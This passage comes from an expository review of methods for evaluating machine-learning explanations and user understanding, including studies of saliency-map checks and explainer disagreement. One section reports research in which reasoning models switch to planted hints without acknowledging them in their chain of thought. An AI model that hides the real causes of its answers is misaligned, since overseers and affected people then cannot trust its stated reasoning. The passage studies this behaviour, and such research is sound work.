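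In a model with more features, resetting one at a time can also create people who could not exist, such as an eighteen-year-old with twenty years in the job. The training data contained no such cases, so the model's output for them may not reveal much. The Remove and Retrain method avoids this by training the model again without the features that the explanation ranks highest. But Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, point out that people often use explanations when they have no access to the model. Retraining also produces a different model from the one that refused A.

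### Known answers and randomised models

Evaluators can avoid resets by testing explanations against a known answer. They generate artificial data in which only certain features determine the correct output, train a model on it, and measure how far the explanation picks out those features. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, review this approach and note that a model can be accurate without using the features its designers intended. An explanation that correctly revealed this would get a poor score. They also report that resets and known-answer tests can give conflicting results for the same explanation.

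In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a more basic check: whether an explanation depends on the model at all. They studied saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a neural network's output. In one test, they replaced the network's learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new maps with the original. In another, they trained a network on pictures with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change a great deal in both tests.

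Maps based on simple gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a small change in each pixel, passed both tests, as did GradCAM. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. Their maps hardly changed even after everything the network had learned was removed, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture without a trained model. A map that outlines a bird looks convincing because people expect a bird classifier's output to depend on the bird.

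Two other methods, Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input, gave mixed results. The shape of the bird stayed visible in their maps after Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of the network. But pixels that had counted for the output now often counted against it, and the correlation with the original map fell to zero when the researchers took the sign of each pixel's value into account. Anyone comparing the maps by eye could have missed this.

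The bank could run the same check by replacing the weights in its loan formula with random numbers and producing A's letter again. If the letter still gives a short credit history as the reason, it wasn't describing the model. Passing the check proves much less than failing it, because a system that always named the least important feature would also pass. Its answer would change with the model but would be wrong every time.

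Failing may not be decisive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when the pictures had more than one object and only one of them determined the label. This makes sense, because in a picture of a single bird the outlines and the relevant pixels are in much the same place, so even a good map can change only a little.

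### What the tests assume

Jacovi and Goldberg trace the existing tests to three assumptions, which they do not fully endorse. The loan model violates each of them in some way.

- **The model assumption** is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Evaluators rely on it when they judge a surrogate by how often it matches the original model. But the bank could store every possible score in an enormous table and get the same decisions without adding anything up.
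- **The prediction assumption** is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Evaluators rely on it when they mark down explanations that change after a tiny change in the input. But an applicant with slightly less than four years in the job still gains points with time, and one with slightly more does not. Their scores are almost the same, yet a faithful local explanation has to change abruptly between them.
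- **The linearity assumption** is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. This is true of the loan score up to the fourth year, but not of the decision, which took A's income and tenure together.

Every explanation simplifies the model, so it will always be wrong for some input. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose judging faithfulness by degree instead. An evaluator would report the tasks or kinds of input for which a method is faithful enough to be useful. For example, "each extra year adds five points" is faithful for A but not for B, who is past the fourth year.

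### When explanation methods disagree

Many practitioners skip these tests and compare several explanations of the same output. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the output. They weren't bothered by differences in the numbers themselves, which nearly all of them considered impossible to compare directly.

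Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. One, feature agreement, is the share of the top features that two explanations have in common. Another, sign agreement, counts a shared feature only if it has the same sign in both. For A's income, debt and tenure, LIME's weights were +1, −1 and +5, and the Shapley values relative to the average applicant were −8, −5 and −10. Across all three features, feature agreement is perfect, but sign agreement is one in three because only debt has the same sign in both.

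Neither explanation of A's score is false. LIME's weights and Shapley values measure different things, so disagreement alone doesn't show that one of them is unfaithful.

Disagreement between explanation methods is very common. Krishna and colleagues applied six methods to several kinds of models. For a neural network that predicted defendants' risk scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. For images divided into patches, LIME and a Shapley-based method agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two gradient-based methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001. Disagreement seemed to grow with the number of features and the complexity of the model. An earlier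 paper, *Order in the Court* (2021), compared six methods on language tasks and found that in most cases none of them agreed.

In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed researchers and data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do. One of the data scientists interviewed earlier had seen one explanation in which bankruptcy counted towards a loan refusal and another in which it counted against refusal, and would trust the prediction only with the former. This person was judging the explanations by plausibility, which would also favour the letter about A's credit history.

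*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. Practitioners would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but two explanations can agree and both be wrong. A better first step is to find out what each method computes and which reference it uses, then drop any that don't answer the reader's question. The evaluator can then run reset tests on the rest.

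### Do people learn more from a truer explanation?

Developers compete for small improvements in faithfulness scores, assuming that users will benefit. Baer and colleagues tested this assumption by controlling exactly how accurate an explanation was. They asked 200 people in the UK and the US, all with at least a bachelor's degree, to predict how an AI would classify wavy lines on a chart.

Each line was a random sequence of ups and downs, and the researchers had added either a peak or a valley in one short stretch. The simulated AI sorted the lines by which of the two they had added. Random peaks and valleys of similar size appeared all along the line, so people could hardly find the relevant stretch without help. A coloured band, made to look like a feature attribution, marked that stretch, but people still had to look at the line there and work out the rule.

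Baer and colleagues shifted the band so that it overlapped the true stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, and each person saw only one of these levels. Everyone practised on 20 lines, learning the AI's answer after each, then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would give an accuracy of .500.

| Overlap | People | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | People who could state the rule |
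|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%, and the difference between 85% and 70% was also significant. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. The estimated drop was .066, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a drop of .148 to a gain of .017, so the true effect could be zero or about three extra errors in 20 predictions. The inconclusive result is unfortunate because Baer and colleagues consider differences of this size plausible between real explanation methods.

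They could rule out a drop in accuracy of .10 or more from 70% to 55%, and they interpret the overall pattern as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%. The flat curve below 70% is weaker evidence for a threshold than it looks, because people at 70% were already close to guessing and their accuracy had little room to fall.

People's scores were also more divided than the averages suggest. With fully faithful explanations, 23 of the 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers correctly, while many of the others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55% faithfulness, nobody got more than 15 right. Less faithful explanations mainly reduced the number of people who worked out the pattern, rather than lowering everyone's score slightly. Baer and colleagues can't say why many people stayed near chance even with fully faithful explanations. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the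 coloured band when asked what pattern the AI used, so some may not have realised they had to look at the line underneath.

Only 12 of the 23 people who predicted well with perfect explanations described the rule correctly, while 9 described a wrong one and 2 reported no pattern. Some of those 11 may have learned the rule without being able to put it into words. People's ratings of the explanations were related to how accurately they predicted only when the explanations were fully faithful.

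Baer and colleagues could control faithfulness so precisely only because the data were synthetic and the AI was simulated. An overlap of 85% doesn't correspond to any particular score on a reset test, so a developer can't look up a real method in the table. Real attributions may also be wrong in ways other than highlighting a neighbouring stretch. The simulated AI never made mistakes, so an explanation that was true of the AI was also true of the task. With a real model, an explanation can be true of the model but not of the task, as with the classifier that relied on "Posting". Every participant got an explanation, so the study can't show whether the poor ones misled people or were merely useless.

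The result still supports checking faithfulness first, because an explanation that is wrong about which parts of the input the model uses can leave almost everyone guessing. But a high faithfulness score is not evidence that people have understood, so understanding has to be tested separately.

### Language models that explain themselves

A language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text, can write an explanation of its own answer. It can also write out its reasoning step by step before answering, which researchers call a chain of thought. Developers have trained some models, called reasoning models, to do this at length. These explanations are easy to read, but the model produces them as it produces any other text, and nothing guarantees that they describe how it reached the answer.

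Researchers usually test a language model's explanations of its own decisions by adding a hint to the input. Suppose a bank has a model decide on loan applications and write the letters explaining its decisions. An evaluator submits an application that the model approves, then submits it again with a note in which the branch manager recommends refusal. If the model now refuses and the letter mentions only the applicant's time in their job, the letter has left out the note that changed the decision.

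Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added misleading cues to questions, such as an answer attributed to an expert or worked examples whose correct answers formed a pattern. The cues changed the models' answers but didn't appear in the written reasoning.

In 2025 Anthropic used this method to test two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's 39%. Further training raised the rate at first, but according to the technology news site The Decoder, it levelled off at 28% on one set of exam questions and 20% on another.

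In a later study, Young tested 12 openly available reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six types of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and was not strongly related to model size. Among the types of hint, the rate was lowest, at 35.5%, when the hint was that the model itself had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation.

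For DeepSeek-R1, Young's figure was 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have been updated, and that he counted acknowledgments more generously. The scoring method matters a great deal. For the 69.7% figure, a single language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. A second procedure, which first searched for telltale phrases and then passed unclear cases to three other language models, gave 82.6% for the same cases. For hints that cited a professor's opinion, the two procedures gave 53.9% and 97.3%. A figure for the faithfulness of a model's reasoning therefore means little without the hints and scoring rule used to produce it.

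Which text the evaluator reads also matters. Reasoning models write a long draft, which users may not see, and then a final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the draft acknowledged the hint but the final answer did not, and in 11.8% neither did. A user who saw only the final answer would not have learned of the hint in about two-thirds of cases.

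Hint tests are useful because the evaluator knows one real cause of the answer, having planted it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) goes further and plants the cause in the model's reasoning trace. For instance, the researchers insert an instruction to leave Einstein out of the answer and a reason for doing so, then check whether the model discloses that reason.

But a model can easily use a hint without writing out any steps, so the results may not apply to problems it can solve only by writing them out. The model might also have switched to the hinted answer by chance, and then there was no influence to report. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is a fair objection to calling such reasoning false, since the steps it does contain may be real. But an applicant whose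 refusal depended on the branch manager's note still wouldn't learn that from reasoning that leaves the note out.

Studies without planted hints have also found unfaithful reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined solutions in which models had taken plainly illogical shortcuts without saying so. When the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet grade its own solutions in a separate session, it flagged all 13 solutions in which people had confirmed such a shortcut. The researchers take this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of these errors. The evidence is rather weak because the model also raised 40 false alarms across the 69 questions.

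Reset tests work even less well on language models than on the loan model. In the July 2026 position paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue that language models break all three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified. The same model can give different answers and explanations to the same question on different runs. Removing a comma can change its answer, so the evaluator can't assume that similar inputs will produce similar outputs. And a model may still label a review as positive after the evaluator has removed every opinion word, because it can fall back on what it learned in training. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, likewise describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and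 models.

Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude that these explanations are highly plausible and could be very useful, though their faithfulness is questionable. They want evaluators to also measure actionability, which is how far an explanation helps people make informed decisions and take effective action. They insist that actionability can't replace faithfulness, because nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. But they also propose treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to assess, rather than as faithful accounts of its reasoning. These two positions are hard to reconcile without asking what the person is going to check.

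In one of their examples, a language model gives a doctor the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leaves the decision to the doctor. The doctor can check each point against the patient's records, so it hardly matters how the model came up with it. A loan officer could use an argument about A's application in the same way. But A has no such check and wants to know why the model refused the loan, so the explanation has to be true of the model.

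## Testing what people actually understand

An explanation can be true of the model and still leave people unable to predict what the model will do. Speith and Langer (2023), in *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, separate tests of the explanation itself, tests of the understanding it produces, and tests of whether it achieves further aims, such as trust or better decisions. Failures are hard to diagnose without the test of understanding. If loan officers decide no better with explanations than without, the bank can't tell whether the officers misunderstood the model or understood it but had no use for what they learned.

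### Understanding as a set of abilities

Nobody can observe understanding directly, so *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) proposes treating it as six abilities that people can demonstrate, ordered roughly from least to most demanding. Someone looking at A's refusal may be able to *recognise* what the output means, *assess* whether it is adequate, *predict* outputs for other applicants, *intervene* to get a different output, *explain* how the model arrived at this one, or *design* a system that does the same job.

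The order is only approximate. A loan officer could explain the whole formula but be unable to assess whether refusing A was sensible, because that takes knowledge of borrowers. People also need different abilities depending on their role. A mostly needs to intervene, by changing something before applying again. An auditor needs to assess the model's past decisions and predict whether it will keep treating people the same way.

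One objection is that people's abilities don't always match their understanding. A person may understand a model but lack the words to explain it, or may recite an explanation without grasping it. Speith and colleagues reply that reciting doesn't count as explaining, nor a lucky guess as predicting, so a careful test should catch both. An evaluator can ask people to rephrase the explanation or make predictions for a range of altered cases. Speith and colleagues accept that such tests are still fallible evidence of understanding in any deeper philosophical sense.

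### Five tests and what each one misses

In forward simulation, a person sees a new applicant and predicts the model's output. If the output is a number, the evaluator can record how far off the prediction was. This tests whether people can predict the output, which they can learn to do by watching inputs and outputs without learning how one leads to the other. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) argues that replicating a process doesn't necessarily mean understanding it. Someone who wrongly believes the bank approves anyone earning 45 or more will still be right about many applicants. The evaluator should therefore include cases that separate the true rule from likely wrong ones, such as an applicant with an income of 46, a debt of 20 and one year in the job, who scores only 31.

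In counterfactual simulation, people reason about a change to the input. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested asking them what must change to get a different output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, instead showed people an edited input and asked what the model would do with it, because this is easier to run on a large scale. Their version tests prediction, while the earlier one tests whether people can work backwards from the result they want, as A has to do. In either version, success on one case may not carry over to another. Someone who knows that two more years of tenure would get A approved may wrongly expect the same for B, who already has the maximum points for tenure.

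Evaluators can also ask people which features matter most and whether raising a feature raises or lowers the output. These questions test a small part of the ability to explain. They barely test whether people know how much a feature changes the output or where its effect stops, such as the point at which extra years no longer count. People who have just seen a bar chart of feature contributions can copy the answer by finding the longest bar. The correct answer also depends on the reference applicant, so the question has to specify one.

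Asking people to state the rule is a fuller test of whether they can explain it. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 30 people to explain in their own words an algorithm that the Austrian employment agency had planned to use to sort job-seekers by their chances of finding work. They analysed the answers with a framework from education research, which also covers whether people can apply what they know, take another person's perspective and reflect on their own thinking. Such interviews show how someone reasons, which a count of correct predictions cannot, but they take a lot of time and favour articulate people. Some participants in Baer and colleagues' experiment predicted the AI well but couldn't state its rule. Buschmeier and colleagues (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*,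 make this distinction between "enabledness", which is knowing how to do or decide something, and "comprehension", which is knowing that something is the case.

The last test is to show people an output and ask whether it is wrong. A person can judge this without being able to predict the model at all. A loan officer may see at once that refusing a particular applicant was absurd but have no idea what the model will do next. Someone who knows the model's formula perfectly, meanwhile, still can't tell from it whether an applicant would have repaid the loan.

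### Stopping people from passing by other means

A person can score well on these tests without learning anything from the explanation, and much of the work of designing the tests is preventing this.

When people are asked to predict a model's output, the evaluator must withhold that output until they have answered. The explanation can also reveal it. LIME, for instance, normally comes with a predicted probability. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that had used the same cases for explaining and for testing. In their own forward simulation test, Hase and Bansal avoided the problem by explaining some cases and testing people on others. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, also removed explanations during the test. They point out that otherwise a method whose pictures only encoded the model's answer would get a perfect score without teaching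 anyone how the model works.

People can also do well on these tests by knowing the subject. If the loan model is accurate, an experienced officer can predict its decisions by guessing who will repay. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal balanced correct and incorrect outputs of each type. A loan test with 20 cases would have five correct approvals, five correct refusals, five wrong approvals and five wrong refusals. Guessing who will repay would then score 50%, as would always answering "refuse". But the test would contain far more errors than the model normally makes, so the score wouldn't show how often officers would predict it correctly at work.

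Another option is to test people before they see anything of the model. In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues first had 200 lay people judge ten cases in an income-prediction task. After a learning phase, the participants predicted the model's output for the same ten cases. Those who had chosen questions in a chat window did better than those who had received all the explanations in one static report (p < .004). Mindlin and colleagues criticise a 2019 study by Cheng and colleagues for omitting the initial test.

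A comparison group should see the same examples without explanations, since people learn something from examples alone. Colin and colleagues added a group that saw an uninformative explanation, a map of what stands out in a picture regardless of the model. This checks whether explanations help merely by making people pay more attention. The evaluator should also require an answer for every case. Otherwise, an explanation that covers only a few easy cases could look better than one that covers them all.

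Finally, the evaluator has to correct for chance. Suppose 15 of 20 loan cases are refusals. Someone who always answers "refuse" scores 75%. A person who scores 80% has achieved only a small part of the remaining possible gain:

(0.80 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 0.20

This is a difference of one case in 20, which could easily be luck. With ten refusals and ten approvals, always giving the same answer would score 50%, so a score of 80% would be 0.60 of the possible gain over that baseline.

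Colin and colleagues use a different correction, dividing the accuracy of people who were given explanations by the accuracy of people who were not. A result above 1 means explanations helped. But an improvement from 50% to 60% and one from 80% to 96% both give 1.2, although the first is a fifth of the possible gain and the second is four fifths. A reader therefore needs the raw percentages as well as the corrected score.

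### Few clear gains from five explanation methods

Hase and Bansal applied most of these rules to five methods. They collected 2,166 predictions from 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One neural network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another used personal records to classify whether someone earned more than $50,000.

LIME was one of the methods. Anchor gives a rule under which the model would very probably make the same prediction. Decision Boundary shows a series of edits that ends in the opposite prediction. Prototype shows the most similar known case. Composite combines the other four.

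In the forward test, people studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then saw the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the model's outputs for edited inputs, first without an explanation of its output for the original input and then with one. The table shows how much their accuracy changed, in percentage points. It groups the same answers twice, once by kind of data and once by kind of test.

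| Method | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes were statistically significant: LIME on income records (p = .014) and Prototype in the counterfactual test (p = .032). About one in 20 comparisons would be significant by chance even if no method worked, so neither result is secure on its own. With margins of error of around eight to 13 points, the study could also have missed useful effects. Because Prototype is a separate neural network that classifies by similarity, its gain doesn't show that this kind of explanation would help people predict an existing model.

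Hase and Bansal tested people before and after showing them explanations, and they attribute any improvement to the explanations because the examples and test cases stayed the same. This conclusion is too strong, since people had also had more practice by the second test. Colin and colleagues object to designs that always put the round without explanations first, and assigned different people to each condition instead.

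In one example, the network judged a review positive, and Anchor gave a single word, "bittersweet", as the condition for that judgment. The edited review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. The output switched to negative, but only seven of 13 answers across all methods predicted this. Anchor's rule specified what would keep the prediction positive but not what would happen without "bittersweet", which is what people needed to know here.

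People also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. For film reviews, they estimated that a rating of 5 rather than 4 on the seven-point scale went with a change in prediction accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points.

### Saliency maps show where to look, not what to look for

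Colin and colleagues ran a larger study of six methods that highlight parts of a picture. They tested 1,150 people online, about 30 in each condition. Participants studied five pictures with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new ones, and did this three times.

The study used three tasks. In the first, the researchers trained a network to tell huskies from wolves on a biased set of pictures, so it relied on backgrounds such as snow and grass. In the second, a network sorted leaves from two plant families that people can't distinguish by shape. In the third, a widely used image classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and half the outputs participants saw were wrong. The table gives accuracy relative to that of people without explanations, combined over the three rounds.

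| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient-times-input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Uninformative map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

GradCAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the huskies and wolves. After the last round of training, people with GradCAM predicted 84.1% of outputs correctly, compared with 62.9% for people without explanations. Simple gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly with the leaves. No method helped with the foxes. A developer who had tested the methods only on the huskies and wolves would have chosen GradCAM and rejected simple gradients, even though simple gradients did slightly better on the leaves.

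Colin and colleagues suggest, based on the uninformative map, that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The evidence is weak, because people who saw that map did slightly better than the baseline on the leaves.

They also compared these results with the methods' scores on a standard reset test of faithfulness. Methods that scored higher were not more useful, and some of the least useful scored near the top. This seems to conflict with Baer and colleagues' finding that people learned more from accurate explanations, but that study changed only the accuracy of one kind of highlight. The six methods here also differed in how cluttered and how easy to read their maps were, and the reset test is an imperfect measure of faithfulness.

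The more convincing account of the failure with foxes is that a map that marks the ears doesn't show whether the network responds to their shape, size or colour. With huskies and wolves, seeing that the map marks the snow is enough to understand what the network uses. Colin and colleagues measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that methods became less useful as similarity increased. This is a correlation across three tasks, so it supports the account without proving it. It still gives evaluators a reason to check whether people could work out a rule from the highlighted parts even if the highlights were perfect.

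### A readable model and an overpriced apartment

People can also learn to predict a model's outputs while becoming worse at noticing its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) found this in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*.

Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a model that added up points for features, much like the loan formula. The model used either two features or eight, and people saw either its formula or a black box. Everyone saw the same apartments with all eight features listed. The versions gave the same rounded predictions in nearly every case, so any difference in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

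In the first experiment, 1,250 people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Seeing the model's formula helped people guess its predictions only when the formula was short. Those who saw a formula with two features were clearly the best of the four groups at guessing (p < .001), while those who saw one with eight features were the worst.

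Predicting the model better didn't lead people to use it better. On ordinary apartments, people with the two-feature formula followed the model no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box, although everyone would have done better on average by simply following it.

The test of error detection relied on a flaw in the model, which added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people shown a black box (p = .003). A second experiment with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels gave the same result.

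In the third experiment, 1,000 participants estimated every price before they learned that there was a model. This time, seeing the formula didn't impair their ability to correct the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that a screen full of numbers had distracted people from the odd layout in the earlier experiments. They tested this on 800 more people by showing some of them a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among people who didn't get the message, those who saw the formula again corrected the model less. Among those who did, the formula made no significant difference for either odd apartment (p = .996 and p = .101), though the second result doesn't rule out a small effect.

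A pilot study suggests that people may also adopt a model's rule as their own. Participants who had seen the two-feature formula gave price estimates closer to the model's, even before they saw its prediction for that apartment. Learning the model well helps people predict its output (forward simulation), but it makes errors harder to spot if they start to give bathrooms the same weight as the model does.

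These experiments tested lay people on one simple model and only a few unusual apartments. Doctors or loan officers might notice unusual cases more readily. The results still show that forward simulation cannot substitute for a test of error detection. They also support having people make their own judgment first and flagging unusual cases, both of which are easy precautions.

### Why knowing the model doesn't reveal its errors

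Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, offer a theory of why explanations help in some tests and not in others. They reviewed 32 studies and concluded that all the behavioural tests of understanding measure one of three things:

- The task's boundary, f, divides inputs by their correct answers. For the bank, it separates applicants who would repay from those who would not.
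- The model's boundary, g, divides inputs by the model's outputs, here approval or refusal.
- The model's errors are the inputs for which f(x) ≠ g(x).

Forward simulation, counterfactual simulation and questions about features all test knowledge of g. If A would have repaid, refusing A a loan is an error, but nobody can discover that from g alone. When there are only two possible answers and a person has seen the model's output, knowing whether it is wrong is the same as knowing the correct answer.

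Chen and colleagues argue that explanations can improve people's understanding of g, but not of f or the errors unless people bring some intuition about the task. By intuition they mean any relevant knowledge or belief, correct or not. Most methods derive explanations from the model alone, and Chen and colleagues assume that the model already makes the best prediction it can from what it has learned. An explanation then adds no evidence about the correct answer. It can show a loan officer that the model gives five points for each year in the job, but the officer needs to know something about borrowers to judge whether that rule is mistaken in A's case. An officer who knows that A has just moved to a better post in the same trade has grounds for overruling the model.

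A person and a model together can therefore outperform both the person alone and the model alone only if the person has useful intuitions. The apartment experiments fit this well. Most people presumably know that a third bathroom adds little to a one-bedroom apartment. The formula didn't supply that knowledge and seems to have distracted people from using it, while the message about the unusual layout prompted them to use it.

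In their experiments, Chen and colleagues controlled the model's outputs out of participants' view. People agreed with the model more often when they lacked the cues needed to apply their intuitions, and also when an explanation matched those intuitions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't directly confirm their theorems. The results also show a danger, because an explanation can increase agreement by matching an intuition that is wrong. For example, the false letter about A's credit history would match what many loan officers believe.

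Their definition of intuition is so broad that the central claim may seem obvious, since nobody can check an answer using only the explanation of whoever gave it. The claim also doesn't cover explanations that add outside evidence, such as repayment records for people who had recently changed jobs. But it corrects a common expectation that a clear enough explanation will let anyone spot a model's mistakes. Evaluators who test whether people can detect errors should record what participants already know about the task and recruit people who know as much as the intended users.

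### Language models in place of people

Testing people is slow when a developer has thousands of explanations to compare, so some researchers use a language model as the simulator instead. One version tests explanations that another language model writes for its own answers. Suppose a bank's language model refuses A and writes that one year in a job is too short. The procedure is as follows:

1. A program creates variations of A's application, for example with three years in the job.
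2. The simulator reads the explanation and predicts the bank model's decision on each variation. If the explanation doesn't imply an answer, the evaluator can leave that variation out.
3. The bank model decides the variations, and the evaluator counts how many predictions were correct.

This test measures what researchers call counterfactual simulatability. If the evaluator leaves out variations for which the explanation implies no answer, a vague explanation could score well on the few it covers. The evaluator should therefore also report the share of variations for which the explanation implied an answer.

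Researchers can score explanations of neurons in a similar way. A neuron is a single unit in a neural network, and its activity is a number that varies with the input. One language model describes what seems to activate the neuron, such as words about debt. Another uses the description to predict the neuron's activity on new text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

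A high score shows that a capable reader could use the explanation to predict the model's answers, provided that the simulator couldn't have predicted them without it. Language models learn from similar text and may give similar answers, so the evaluator also needs to run the simulator without the explanation. If the simulator predicts 85% of answers correctly without the explanation and 88% with it, the explanation has added only 3 of a possible 15 percentage points, or 20% of the possible gain.

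The simulator's score doesn't show that people would do as well. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants found it hard to remember what they had learned from the examples, whereas a language model can have all the examples in its input while it answers. People may also overlook an important detail among many numbers, as the apartment buyers apparently did, or interpret an explanation through beliefs that the simulator's answers don't reflect. Telling the simulator to answer like a layperson doesn't solve this, because the evaluator would still have to check that laypeople answer that way.

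A low score is useful for screening, because if a strong language model can't predict anything from a written explanation, the explanation probably lacks the necessary information. The developer can then revise it before recruiting anyone. The evaluator should test a sample of the remaining explanations on people and check that people and the model rank them in the same order. This need not be expensive, since Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method on one task with people at about $50.

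## Measuring perceived understanding, and why it runs ahead of real understanding

Asking people how well they understand a model is even easier than testing them, because one question is enough and nobody has to work out the correct answers. Many researchers therefore judge explanations by interviews and questionnaires, as *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) found. But people often overrate their understanding, and their ratings may not change when an explanation gets better or worse.

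### Single ratings and the Explanation Satisfaction Scale

The simplest way to measure perceived understanding is to ask people how much they agree with a single statement. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, had people rate "I understand the admission algorithm" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Nothing fixes what the numbers mean, so two people who feel they understand the algorithm equally well may give different ratings.

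Describing some of the points on the scale helps. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) told participants that 1 meant they could name the model's features and what it predicts, 4 meant they also knew the relative importance of the features, and 7 meant they knew the effect of particular values and how features interact. For the loan model, someone who knows only that the bank looks at income, debt and years in the job would be a 1. To be a 7, they would have to know that each of the first four years in the job adds five points and later years add none.

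The Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which Hoffman and colleagues developed, has eight statements. In the version that *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) reproduces, people use a five-point scale to say how far they agree that

1. they understand how the model works,
2. the explanation is satisfactory,
3. it has enough detail,
4. it appears complete,
5. it tells them how to use the model,
6. it is useful for the intended goals,
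7. it shows them how accurate the model is, and
8. it lets them judge when to trust the model and when not to.

Only the first statement is directly about understanding, so a total score mixes understanding with other things. People can't tell whether the last two are true from how they feel. Someone who received the false letter about credit history might sincerely but wrongly agree that it shows when to trust the model.

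The evidence for the scale's validity is thin. Hoffman and colleagues drafted nine statements and asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable AI researchers whether each was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. They dropped one, about irrelevant details, because many people found it confusing. On their index of agreement, which runs from −1 to +1, the averages for different groups of raters ranged from 0.43 to 0.60, and the minimum they cite is 0.50. This shows that specialists found the statements reasonably relevant, but not that the scale can distinguish a good explanation from a bad one.

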